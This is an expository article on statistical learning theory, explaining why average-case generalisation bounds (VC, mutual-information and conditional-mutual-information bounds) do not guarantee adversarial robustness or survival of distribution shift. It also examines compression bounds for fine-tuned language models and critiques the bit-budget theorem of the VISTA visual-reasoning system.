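# Why average-case generalisation bounds do not guarantee worst-case robustness or survival of distribution shift

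## What an average-case guarantee promises

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule learned from examples will work on new ones. Its best-known results, generalisation bounds, limit how far a model's average error on new data can exceed its average error on the training data, provided that both datasets come from the same source. Because these bounds apply only to average error on data from that source, they do not cover inputs chosen to fool the model or data from a changed source, both of which may occur when the model is used.

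Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, set out a precise model of learning from a computational viewpoint. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, extended it to concepts that correspond to regions of space. In their model, the training examples come from one fixed probability distribution, and error is measured under that same distribution. Concern about worst cases grew in 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took networks that misread between 1.5% and 1.9% of fresh handwritten digits and searched for small changes to the images that would alter the answer. They found such a change, usually hard to see, for every image they tried, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer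 from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) lists more than a decade of attacks, defences and attempted explanations.

### Risk, sample and gap

An example is a pair $(x, y)$ of an input $x$, such as a photograph, and its correct label $y$, such as "cat". A classifier $h$ assigns a label to every possible input. A loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the classifier's answer is on one example. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which makes the average loss equal to the error rate.

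Behind the examples stands a probability distribution $D$, which fixes how likely each pair is. Nobody knows $D$. The learner has only a training sample $S$ of $n$ examples from it, and so there are two averages to keep apart. The population risk is the expected loss on a fresh example from $D$, and the empirical risk is the average loss on the sample:

$$L_D(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(h,x,y)], \qquad L_S(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h,x_i,y_i).$$

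The generalisation gap is the population risk minus the empirical risk, $L_D(h) - L_S(h)$. A learner can compute the empirical risk but not the population risk, so a bound on the gap is useful because adding it to the empirical risk gives an upper bound on the population risk. Terminology is inconsistent across the literature. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, use "generalization error" for the gap, while Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, use it for the population risk.

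The gap between empirical risk and population risk can be large. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David imagine a newcomer to an island who wants to predict from colour and softness whether a papaya is tasty. Half of the island's papayas are tasty. A rule that returns the recorded label for any papaya in the sample and "not tasty" for every other papaya has an empirical risk of zero but a population risk of one half. Theorists call this overfitting.

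An average-case guarantee needs some link between the sample and future data, and the usual link is the assumption that draws are independent and identically distributed. Each training example comes from a distribution $D$, no draw influences another, and the population risk is defined over the same $D$. Independence lets chance errors in the sample average out, and the shared distribution makes the sample informative about new data.

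### Two yardsticks: VC dimension and information

Whether a learner overfits depends partly on how flexible its class of classifiers is. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures this flexibility as the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose the input is a single number and each classifier answers "yes" below some cut-off and "no" from the cut-off upward. One point can get either label, depending on the cut-off, but with two points, no cut-off gives "no" to the smaller and "yes" to the larger. So this class has VC dimension 1, although it contains infinitely many classifiers. The number of adjustable parameters is not a substitute for the VC dimension. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention a class built from sine waves that has one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

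A class is learnable from a sample whose size does not depend on $D$ if and only if its VC dimension is finite. For thresholds, suppose some true cut-off labels everything correctly and the learner chooses any cut-off that fits the sample. Its error can exceed $\varepsilon$ only if the sample missed a strip of probability $\varepsilon$ on one side of the true cut-off. The chance of missing a given strip in $n$ draws is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, and there are two strips, so $\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples keep the chance of failure below $\delta$. For an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, 369 examples are enough. But $D$ determines the strips' probabilities, so if new data came mostly from inside one strip, the 369 examples would guarantee nothing about the error on those data.

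Other bounds on the gap use information in place of VC dimension. The entropy of a random quantity $X$ is

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{1}{p(x)},$$

and it measures how uncertain the outcome is. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a fair coin has an entropy of exactly one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to guess. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one quantity that comes from learning another: $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$. Let a friend toss a fair coin out of sight and report the result. If the report is always true, it carries one bit about the toss. If the friend misreports one toss in ten at random, it carries 0.53 bits, and if the friend ignores the coin and makes the answer up, it carries none.

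With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.693 nats. The usual bounds take nats, so 1,000 bits should be entered as 693. Leaving the figure in bits inflates a square-root bound by about a fifth. In generalisation theory the two quantities are the training sample and the finished model, and the less information the model contains about its sample, the smaller its expected gap must be.

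### A classifier with 1% error

Suppose developers train a classifier to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. They test it on 10,000 photographs from the same source as the training data, none of them used in training, and it gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 1%. This rate typically varies by about a tenth of a percentage point depending on which photographs happen to be in the test set, so the population risk is close to 1%.

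If the classifier's average error is 1%, it will mislabel about 10,000 of a million further photographs from the source, and a batch of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one mistake. The average also limits the error on any particular kind of photograph, but the limit weakens fast as the kind gets rarer. If a kind makes up a share $p$ of the source, the error on it is at most $0.01/p$, which is 2% for a kind that makes up half of all photographs and 10% for one that makes up a tenth. If one photograph in a hundred shows an animal at night, the classifier may be wrong about every one of those and right about everything else.

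A 1% error rate does not imply that mistakes are spread evenly, or that a given photograph still has a 1% chance of being misread once something is known about it. It also does not apply to photographs that someone has edited to fool the classifier, or to photographs from another source. If a shelter takes its pictures at night, the classifier could misread all of them even though the 1% figure is correct.

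### Three promises

Calling a classifier reliable can refer to any of three guarantees. They sound alike in words, but their formal statements differ in where "for all" appears. In the table, $U(x)$ is the perturbation set of $x$, the set of altered versions that an adversary may submit in place of $x$, and $F$ is a stated family of distributions.

| Promise | In symbols | Where "for all" stands |
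|---|---|---|
| Small average error on the same distribution | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y] \le \varepsilon$ | In front of the whole theorem: for all $D$, with the same $D$ for training and for use |
| Small robust risk | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\sup_{z\in U(x)}\mathbf{1}[h(z)\neq y] \le \varepsilon$ | Inside the average: for each example, all $z$ in $U(x)$ |
| Small error on every distribution in a family | $\sup_{Q\in F}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y] \le \varepsilon$ | After training and before the average: for one finished $h$, all $Q$ in $F$ |

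Theorists call same-distribution guarantees "distribution-free", which makes them easy to over-read. Blumer and colleagues require their sample sizes to work for every distribution $D$, meaning that whatever $D$ is, a learner trained on $D$ will probably do well on $D$. Protection against a changed source requires that a learner trained on $D$ will probably do well on every distribution $Q$ in the set $F$.

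The formula for robust risk comes from *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019). It counts an example as an error if at least one allowed alteration of it gets the wrong label. If $U(x)$ contains only $x$, the adversary can change nothing, and robust risk equals population risk. The worst error over a family $F$ of distributions comes from distributionally robust optimisation. $F$ is often a ball of distributions around the training sample, with a radius that the user picks, as in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015).

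A small average error implies neither worst-case robustness nor survival of distribution shift. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) show why with a toy case in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, adapted here to the cat-and-dog classifier. Suppose that every photograph from the source has a red top-left pixel, and that the classifier $c$, which has 1% error, ignores this pixel. A second classifier $h$ gives the same answer as $c$ when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow.

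On photographs from the source, $c$ and $h$ always agree, so they have the same population risk, the same empirical risk on every sample and the same gap. None of these quantities can therefore be used to distinguish them. If an adversary can repaint the corner pixel yellow, the robust risk of $c$ is still 1%, but that of $h$ is 100%, because the adversary can make every correct answer wrong by repainting and leave the other photographs alone. If the source instead changes so that all new photographs have a yellow corner pixel but are otherwise as before, the error of $c$ stays at 1% and that of $h$ rises to 99%.

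Such a flaw can arise without anyone building it in. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network to read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy on test images. They then shifted each pixel by up to 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, using a single gradient calculation to choose the direction that would raise the loss. Accuracy fell to 6.4%. The robust risk on those images is therefore at least 93.6%, since a stronger attack could only add errors.

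By the definitions above, a network can generalise well and still be vulnerable to adversarial inputs, although Szegedy and colleagues wrote that their result seemed to contradict the networks' high generalisation performance. They suggested that adversarial inputs might be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to virtually every test image. An average over $D$ gives such inputs almost no weight, while a supremum over $U(x)$ takes them into account however improbable they are.

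A worst-case guarantee can imply an average-case one. If $U(x)$ contains $x$, robust risk is at least as large as population risk, so a low robust risk implies a low population risk. Likewise, if $F$ contains $D$, a small worst-case error over $F$ implies a small error on $D$. Robust risk is also, technicalities aside, the worst error over the family of distributions that an adversary can produce by drawing examples from $D$ and moving each input within its perturbation set. If the perturbation sets are small, that family includes only small local changes, so a low robust risk is no evidence about performance on photographs from a different camera. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes an intermediate guarantee that covers most perturbations instead of all of them, on the grounds that training against the very worst case is too conservative.

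### Two averages in one bound

Some bounds are weaker than the same-distribution promise in the table, because they average twice. Xu and Raginsky bound the quantity

$$\mathbb{E}_{S,W}\,[L_D(W) - L_S(W)],$$

where $W$ is the model that training produces from the sample $S$. The population risk $L_D(W)$ is already an average over test inputs. The outer expectation then averages over training samples, and over any randomness in the training procedure.

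A user has one model trained on one sample, and an average over training samples can hide a bad draw. An expected error of 1% could come from a procedure that has 1% error in every run, or from one that is perfect in 49 runs out of 50 and has 50% error in the other. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give an example of a bad draw: 70% of the papayas on an island are tasty, but every one in the sample is bad, so the learner decides that no papaya is tasty. With a sample of five papayas, this happens about once in 400 times, and the resulting rule has an error of 70%. The expected gap between training error and true error can also be zero because runs where training error is too low cancel runs where it is too high.

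Some bounds address the limitations of the outer average. Xu and Raginsky prove separate bounds on the expected absolute value of the gap and on the probability that it is large, and *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) derives expected and high-probability bounds within one framework. Even without these results, error is never negative, which gives a crude limit. If the expected error is 1%, at most one run in ten can end above 10%.

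None of this changes the inner average. Even if the user knew for certain, with no allowance for an unlucky sample, that this model errs on exactly 1% of photographs from $D$, the model could still be either $c$ or $h$.

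## How limiting what a learner absorbs bounds its generalisation gap

Information bounds on the generalisation gap grew out of a problem in statistics. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, describe an analyst who measures 2,000 genes in 1,000 people and reports the gene that correlates best with weight loss. When someone repeats the study the correlation usually shrinks, because the analyst picked the gene partly for its luck. Russo and Zou proved that this bias is small if the choice of gene has little mutual information with the noise in the data. Xu and Raginsky carried the argument over to learning, with the trained model in place of the chosen gene and the expected generalisation gap in place of the bias. For a model $W$, a sample $S$ of $n$ examples and a loss between 0 and 1, their theorem gives

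$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[L_D(W)-L_S(W)]\bigr| \le \sqrt{\frac{I(S;W)}{2n}},$$

with the mutual information in nats.

### Deriving the bound

The model depends on the sample $S$ it was trained on. The proof compares the pair formed by the model and $S$ with the pair formed by the same model and a second sample $\bar S$, drawn from $D$ and not used in training. Overfitting makes the model perform better on $S$ than on $\bar S$, so the generalisation gap reflects how much the two pairs differ.

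Mutual information measures the same difference. Write $P$ for the distribution of true pairs and $R$ for the distribution of artificial ones. Then $I(S;W)$ equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\ln\frac{P}{R}\right],$$

which averages the logarithm of how many times likelier a pair is under $P$ than under $R$. The next step is a change-of-measure inequality, which Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, write out in full. For any function $g$ of a sample and a model,

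$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R) \ge \mathbb{E}_P[g] - \ln \mathbb{E}_R[e^{g}].$$

This holds because the left side minus the right side equals the KL divergence between $P$ and the distribution proportional to $R\,e^{g}$, and KL divergence is never negative.

Now take $g(s,w) = \lambda\,(L_D(w) - L_s(w))$ for some $\lambda > 0$. On true pairs, $g$ averages $\lambda G$, where $G$ is the expected gap. On artificial pairs, hold the model $w$ fixed. Its empirical risk on $\bar S$ is an average of $n$ independent losses between 0 and 1, and the expected value of that average is exactly $L_D(w)$. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random quantities, then gives $\mathbb{E}_R[e^{g}] \le e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}$. Putting the pieces together,

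$$I(S;W) \ge \lambda G - \frac{\lambda^2}{8n}.$$

The right side is largest at $\lambda = 4nG$, where it equals $2nG^2$, so $G \le \sqrt{I(S;W)/(2n)}$. The same argument with $-g$ bounds the gap from below.

The shared distribution enters where the expected empirical risk on $\bar S$ equals $L_D(w)$. That is true only because the training examples and the future examples both come from $D$. If future examples come from another distribution $Q$, the best the argument can give is

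$$\mathbb{E}[L_Q(W)-L_S(W)] \le \sqrt{\frac{I(S;W)}{2n}} + \mathbb{E}[L_Q(W)-L_D(W)],$$

and the last term contains neither $n$ nor $I(S;W)$. A learner that ignores its sample and always outputs $h$, the corner-pixel classifier, absorbs zero bits and has an expected gap of zero, but it still fails on photographs with a yellow corner. The theorem does hold for any loss between 0 and 1, robust loss included, but then the training error must be robust too.

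The bound guarantees a gap of at most $G$ if the information the model stores from its sample satisfies $I(S;W) \le 2nG^2$. With 641 examples, guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 percentage points limits this information to $2 \times 641 \times 0.1^2 = 12.8$ nats, or 18.5 bits. A learner that picks from a fixed list of up to about 370,000 classifiers always stays within this limit, because its choice has an entropy of at most 12.8 nats. The limit scales with the square of the gap, so guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 point would allow less than a fifth of a bit.

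In some cases the bound is nearly exact. If the analyst's 2,000 correlations were independent Gaussian noise, choosing the largest would use $\ln 2000 = 7.6$ nats of information, and Russo and Zou's bound on the bias would be 3.9 standard deviations. They show that the true bias in this case approaches the bound as the number of candidates grows.

### From an average run to a single run

All of this concerns the expected gap. Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, bound the probability of a bad run instead. They study what they call $d$-bit information learners, whose models hold at most $d$ bits about the sample, and prove that

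$$\Pr\bigl[\,|L_D(W)-L_S(W)| > \varepsilon\,\bigr] < \frac{d+1}{2n\varepsilon^2-1}.$$

The proof again uses a change of measure, this time for the event that the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$. That event is exponentially rare on artificial pairs, and $d$ bits of dependence can raise its probability by only a limited amount.

For a learner that absorbs 18.5 bits, 641 examples keep the expected gap within 10 points. Keeping the gap of a single run within 10 points with 95% confidence takes about 19,500 examples, 30 times as many, and 99% confidence takes about 97,500. The learner with a fixed list of 370,000 classifiers needs far fewer examples for the same confidence. For each classifier on the list, the chance of a misleading sample falls exponentially with $n$, and adding up those chances shows that about 830 examples are enough for 95% confidence and 910 for 99%.

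The difference arises because mutual information is an average, so it can be small even if the learner's output occasionally reveals a great deal about the sample. Bassily and colleagues build such a learner for a problem where the correct answer is always "yes". They choose in advance roughly $2^n/n$ sets of inputs, each covering at most half the domain, such that the whole sample falls inside one of the sets about once in $n$ runs. When that happens, the learner outputs "yes" inside the set and "no" outside it, which fits the sample perfectly but is wrong on at least half of all inputs. Otherwise it outputs "yes" everywhere. Naming the set takes about $n$ bits, but the learner does so only about once in $n$ runs, so the average stays at a few bits however large $n$ is. Therefore, no bound based on mutual information alone can avoid requiring many more examples for high confidence.

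Maximal leakage, a stricter measure of information, can bound the probability of a large gap. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the model can improve anyone's chance of guessing a fact about the sample. If the leakage is $\mathcal{L}$ nats, the probability of a gap of at least $\varepsilon$ with $n$ examples is at most $2e^{\mathcal{L}-2n\varepsilon^2}$, so a leakage of 12.8 nats brings the requirement back to about 830 examples. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) sharpens the change-of-measure inequalities for several other measures of divergence. For KL divergence, which is used to define mutual information, its method only recovers the best inequality already known.

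### Harmless learners with infinite information

Mutual information can also be far too pessimistic. Bu and colleagues consider a learner that estimates the mean of Gaussian data by averaging its sample. The average is a real number with unlimited digits, and the sample determines every one of them, so $I(S;W)$ is infinite. Yet the expected gap in squared error is only $2\sigma^2/n$ for one-dimensional data with variance $\sigma^2$. Their remedy is to measure what the model reveals about each example $Z_i$ separately. For a loss between 0 and 1 their bound is

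$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{\frac{I(W;Z_i)}{2}},$$

which is never larger than the original. An average of many numbers reveals little about any one of them, so the individual terms stay finite.

The information a learner absorbs is hard to bound even for threshold classifiers, whose VC dimension is 1. Bassily and colleagues proved that any learner that always outputs a cut-off consistent with its sample must, for some distribution on $N$ possible inputs, reveal information of order $(\log\log N)/n^2$. This grows extremely slowly with $N$, but on the real line $N$ is infinite, so no finite bound exists. Computers round their numbers, however, and a cut-off stored in 64 bits can hold at most 44.4 nats, so with 369 examples the expected gap is at most 25 percentage points. This bound is weak, since the same 369 examples are enough for 1% error with 95% confidence by the strip-counting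 argument.

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, trace the problem to the fact that a single data point from a continuous distribution already carries infinite information. They fix it with a thought experiment. Draw $n$ pairs of examples from $D$, and for each pair toss a fair coin to decide which example goes into the training sample. The other one, called a ghost, stays unused. Then show an observer all $2n$ examples and the trained model, and ask how much the model reveals about the coin tosses. With $\tilde Z$ for the doubled sample and $U$ for the tosses, the conditional mutual information is $\mathrm{CMI} = I(W;U \mid \tilde Z)$, and

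$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[L_D(W)-L_S(W)]\bigr| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{CMI}}{n}}.$$

The proof follows the earlier pattern but uses fresh coin tosses instead of a fresh sample. It also assumes, as before, that future data come from $D$, because the ghost examples that represent those data are drawn from $D$.

Each toss contributes at most one bit, so CMI never exceeds $n$ bits. A learner that reveals its entire sample reaches that maximum, and the bound becomes $\sqrt{2\ln 2} \approx 1.18$. Theorists call such a bound vacuous because every classifier satisfies it. The bound becomes informative when CMI falls below half a nat per example.

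Conditional mutual information (CMI) gives an informative bound for thresholds. If the learner puts its cut-off at the smallest example labelled "no", its output depends on a single training example. Steinke and Zakynthinou show that a learner whose output depends on only $k$ of its $n$ training examples has a CMI of at most $k\ln(2n)$, which is 6.6 nats for 369 examples. They also prove a sharper bound of $3\,\mathrm{CMI}/n$ on the expected population risk of learners that make no training errors, which is 5.4% here.

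### Accuracy can force a learner to leak

In stochastic convex optimisation, such as logistic regression, the learner picks a parameter vector, and the loss on each example is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of that vector. In 2024 Attias and colleagues constructed such problems where every learner that reliably comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible risk has a CMI of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. When $\varepsilon$ is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, the CMI is of order $n$, so the CMI bound stays constant as the sample grows, while the true gap shrinks.

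In *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) argue that these failures are not inherent to the method. Because the counterexamples need many more parameters than training examples, they project the model onto a few random directions, round the result, and apply the CMI bound to this compressed model, adding a term for how much compression changes the gap. On the same problems, their bound falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. They also show that for every learner that memorises its data, there is another that does not and has a comparable gap. They conclude that memorisation is unnecessary for good generalisation, though a learner with a small gap can still produce a poor model.

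Accuracy is harder to achieve without leaking information. *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (Yueksel, 2026) considers an observer who sees only the difference between the model's losses on the two examples of each pair. The setting is a class of linear predictors, including ridge-regularised logistic regression, with at least on the order of $n$ parameters. Any learner that is accurate across a whole family of distributions, at the smallest sample size that permits such accuracy, must leak on the order of $n$ bits through these differences for some member of the family. The constant can be very small, and in one worked case the guaranteed leak is about 0.0004 bits per example. Even so, bounds scaled to the full range of the loss cannot shrink to zero here, although the generalisation gap does. Scaling them to the typical size of the loss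 differences restores the right rate. But that typical size alone gives a bound with the same rate and no information term, so counting bits seems to explain very little for these learners.

### A language model tuned with 13 numbers

Bit counting gives a much tighter bound when the learned object is small. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, on 7,500 maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Their method, TinyLoRA, freezes the model's original weights and adds a combination of fixed random changes to its weight matrices. Training adjusts only the coefficients of that combination, which many layers share. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model samples answers and training reinforces the correct ones. Adjusting 13 coefficients of 16 bits each (26 bytes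 in total) raised accuracy on held-out problems from 76% to 91%.

An adapter of 208 bits can hold at most 208 bits of information about its training problems, regardless of how it was trained. That is 144 nats, so the expected gap in accuracy is at most $\sqrt{144/15{,}000}$, or 9.8 percentage points. The table gives the same bound for other adapter sizes, at 16 bits per parameter.

| Trained parameters | Bits | Accuracy on held-out problems | Bound on the expected gap |
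|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | about 80% | 2.7 points |
| 13 | 208 | 91% | 9.8 points |
| 120 | 1,920 | 95% | 30 points |
| 10,000 | 160,000 | 95% | vacuous (272 points) |

Measured accuracy holds up as the bound loosens, so the last row shows the limits of the bound rather than overfitting. The bound becomes vacuous at about 1,350 parameters.

Because 208 bits is a maximum, the fixed-list argument applies, and requiring 95% confidence raises the bound only from 9.8 to 9.9 points. If 208 bits were only an average, the theorem for $d$-bit learners would give a bound of 53 points.

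The calculation assumes that the base model does not depend on the 7,500 problems. If Qwen's original training data included those problems, its weights contain information about them that the 208 bits leave out. Morris and colleagues raise the possibility that Qwen was trained on similar examples, after finding that Llama models need roughly ten times as many trained parameters to perform as well. They also tried seven learning rates and kept the best. This does not raise the bit count, because the result is still one of $2^{208}$ adapters, but the 91% may be too high if they chose the rate using the held-out problems.

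It is also unclear how much the model learned. In a second table, taken partly from other researchers' evaluations, the same untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, which suggests that some of the 15-point gain came from the format of the answers. Morris and colleagues propose that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style. Limiting what a model can absorb also does not ensure low error. With ordinary supervised training on worked solutions, 13 parameters reached only 83%, even though the same bound on the gap applied.

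Tuning very few parameters can work with more than one training method. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tuned eight or fewer parameters in each of ten models from four families. They replaced reinforcement learning with a search that tries a setting, counts the problems solved and uses a statistical model to pick the next setting. With up to four parameters, the search matched or beat reinforcement learning overall. Four 16-bit parameters and 7,500 training problems would bound the generalisation gap at 5.4 percentage points.

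A prompt is another small learned object, but a short prompt does not always give a useful bound. Twenty tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 take 216 nats to specify if all sequences are treated as equally likely, and with 100 examples the resulting bound is 104%, which is vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) therefore uses more informative priors, which are probabilities assigned to prompts in advance. More probable prompts get shorter codes and therefore tighter bounds.

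### Code lengths for whole language models

The same idea covers entire networks if they compress well. Fix a code before seeing the data, and let $C(h)$ be the length in nats of the code for model $h$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the code satisfies

$$L_D(h) - L_S(h) \le \sqrt{\frac{C(h)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for a loss between 0 and 1. According to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), Zhou and colleagues used code length in 2019 to measure the complexity of networks with fewer parameters or coarser weights, and Lotfi and colleagues later tightened the approach and extended it to language models.

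Choosing $n$ is harder for text because the tokens in a document depend on one another, so only whole documents can count as independent examples. Modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) report in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that a non-vacuous bound at the document level requires compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which severely degrades its performance.

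They count tokens instead, which gives a weaker guarantee. Their bound covers the expected loss when each next token is drawn afresh but the text before it stays as it was in training, so it does not cover new documents. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token. For a typical model with a vocabulary of 50,000, three bits per parameter and twenty training tokens per parameter, they estimate a gap of at most 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is about 2 nats and random guessing gives a loss of about 11, so the bound is informative but nearly as large as the training loss. It tightens as models grow, because the loss varies less from token to token and rounding the weights degrades the model less.

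*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) shortens the code by recording how a model learned. A student model generates candidate batches of training text from a known random seed, a stronger teacher picks one, and the student trains on it. The code stores only the teacher's picks, and anyone with the seed and the student's starting point can use them to rebuild the student. Each pick takes few bits when the teacher and student already make similar predictions. The whole code takes about one bit per parameter and gives the tightest bounds yet for models with billions of parameters. In the example of Finzi and colleagues, going from three bits per parameter to one would cut the largest term from about 1.2 nats per token to about 0.4.

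However, the guarantee applies only to the student, not the teacher. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) makes the same objection to compression bounds in general, that they hold for the compressed model but may fail for the original, which is usually the one people use.

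## Limiting what a learner sees: the bit-budget bound and what it is worth

Limiting what a model stores about its whole training sample can give a bound on overfitting. A designer can also limit what the learner receives about each input by passing the input through a narrow interface. Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, distinguish these approaches as compressed models and compressed inputs. The two involve different mathematics, and a theorem published with a recent vision system shows what goes wrong when a limit on the input is treated as a limit on the model.

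### A reasoner without eyes

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, built the VISTA system to stop models from relying on misleading cues when they answer questions about photographs. In one of their examples, the question is whether the men in a picture are assembling parts of a building. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text together, wrongly answers yes because of the scaffolding and work clothes.

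VISTA divides the job between two models. The reasoner is a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, that receives only text and not the photograph. The sensor is a vision-language model, either Qwen2.5-VL-7B or the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision. Ye and colleagues keep the sensor frozen and train only the reasoner.

The reasoner starts with the question and its answer options. In each round it writes out its reasoning, then either gives a final answer or sends the sensor a short query. The sensor receives only the photograph and that query, not the original question, the options or any earlier exchange. Its reply is added to the reasoner's history for the next round. The dialogue ends when the reasoner answers or after 24 rounds.

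The sensor's instructions allow six kinds of query: whether something is present, its basic properties, where things are, simple activities, visible text, and counts. The sensor may also give one brief overview of the scene. It must refuse any query that requires outside knowledge, guessing someone's intentions, or several steps of inference. For example, it answers "Is the mug red?" but refuses a question about a person's profession. After a refusal, the reasoner has to find simpler queries. In the building example, it asks what the men are doing and concludes that they are not assembling anything.

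Ye and colleagues trained the reasoner by reinforcement learning on 641 multiple-choice questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They also offer a theorem to explain why a narrow interface should reduce overfitting.

### The proof, line by line

Let $T$ be the maximum number of rounds and $\Sigma_\perp$ the finite set of possible replies, refusal included. The transcript $Z$ of a photograph is the sequence of replies it produces. A training example then consists of a transcript $Z_i$, a question $Q_i$ and a label $Y_i$, the loss lies between 0 and 1, and $W$ stands for the trained weights. A sequence of $T$ replies can carry at most

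$$C = T\ln|\Sigma_\perp|$$

nats, and this is the interface's bit budget per example. If the only replies are yes, no and a refusal, one round carries up to 1.1 nats and 24 rounds up to 26.4 nats, or 38 bits.

The proof starts from a lemma that Ye and colleagues attribute to Steinke and Zakynthinou:

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[L_S(W)-L_D(W)]\bigr| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,I(W;Z^n\mid Q^n,Y^n)}.$$

Here $Z^n$, $Q^n$ and $Y^n$ are the transcripts, questions and labels of all $n$ training examples. The weights cannot reveal more about the transcripts than the transcripts contain, so

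$$I(W;Z^n\mid Q^n,Y^n) \le H(Z^n\mid Q^n,Y^n).$$

The entropy of a collection is at most the sum of the entropies of its parts. Splitting the transcripts first by example and then by round gives

$$H(Z^n\mid Q^n,Y^n) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(Z_{i,t}\mid Q_i,Y_i,Z_{i,<t}),$$

where $Z_{i,<t}$ stands for the replies before round $t$. A single reply is one of $|\Sigma_\perp|$ possibilities, so each term is at most $\ln|\Sigma_\perp|$ and the double sum is at most $nC$. Putting $nC$ into the lemma cancels $n$ and leaves

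$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[L_S(W)-L_D(W)]\bigr| \le \sqrt{2C}.$$

Ye and colleagues conclude that a smaller budget means less overfitting. They add that the bound "does not alone guarantee worst-case adversarial robustness" and does not account for distribution shift without extra assumptions. Both caveats are correct because the theorem concerns an average over the distribution the training data came from. The bound also does not guarantee average-case performance.

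### Larger than the largest possible loss

The bound is the same for ten examples as for ten million. This is a weakness, though Ye and colleagues list it among the theorem's implications. Information bounds normally tighten with more data because the information in the model grows more slowly than the number of examples, $n$. With a per-example budget, that information can grow as fast as $n$. If each of 641 photographs delivers one bit, the model may end up holding 641 bits.

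A bound that does not depend on $n$ can be useful if the other quantity in it can be made small. In a differentially private learner, changing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Steinke and Zakynthinou note that such a learner stores at most $\varepsilon^2 n/2$ nats about its sample. Its expected gap is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ for every $n$. A designer who wants an expected gap of at most 5 points can set $\varepsilon$ to 0.05.

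An interface allows no such adjustment. Its smallest useful budget is a single yes/no answer, for which $C = \ln 2$ and the bound is $\sqrt{2\ln 2} = 1.18$, which is already vacuous. The bound falls below 1 only when the budget is less than half a nat, which means fewer than 1.65 possible replies, and an interface with only one possible reply conveys nothing. With 24 rounds of yes, no or refusal, the bound is 7.3. VISTA's real sensor may reply with a short phrase or a sentence. If a reply can be any sequence of twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the budget over 24 rounds is about 5,200 nats and the bound is 102.

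The proof's intermediate lines give a tighter bound than its conclusion. If a query gets the answer yes for 95% of photographs regardless of the label, the reply has an entropy of only 0.2 nats, and the bound would be 0.63. But that figure depends on the lemma, which is false as printed.

### Two ways to break it

Suppose that all the training questions are different, and that the reasoner ignores the sensor, memorises the correct answer to each one, and guesses on any other question. This lookup table depends only on the questions and labels, so given those it carries no information about the transcripts, and $I(W;Z^n\mid Q^n,Y^n) = 0$. The lemma then gives an expected gap of zero. But the training error is zero, and with four equally likely options the error on new questions is 75%.

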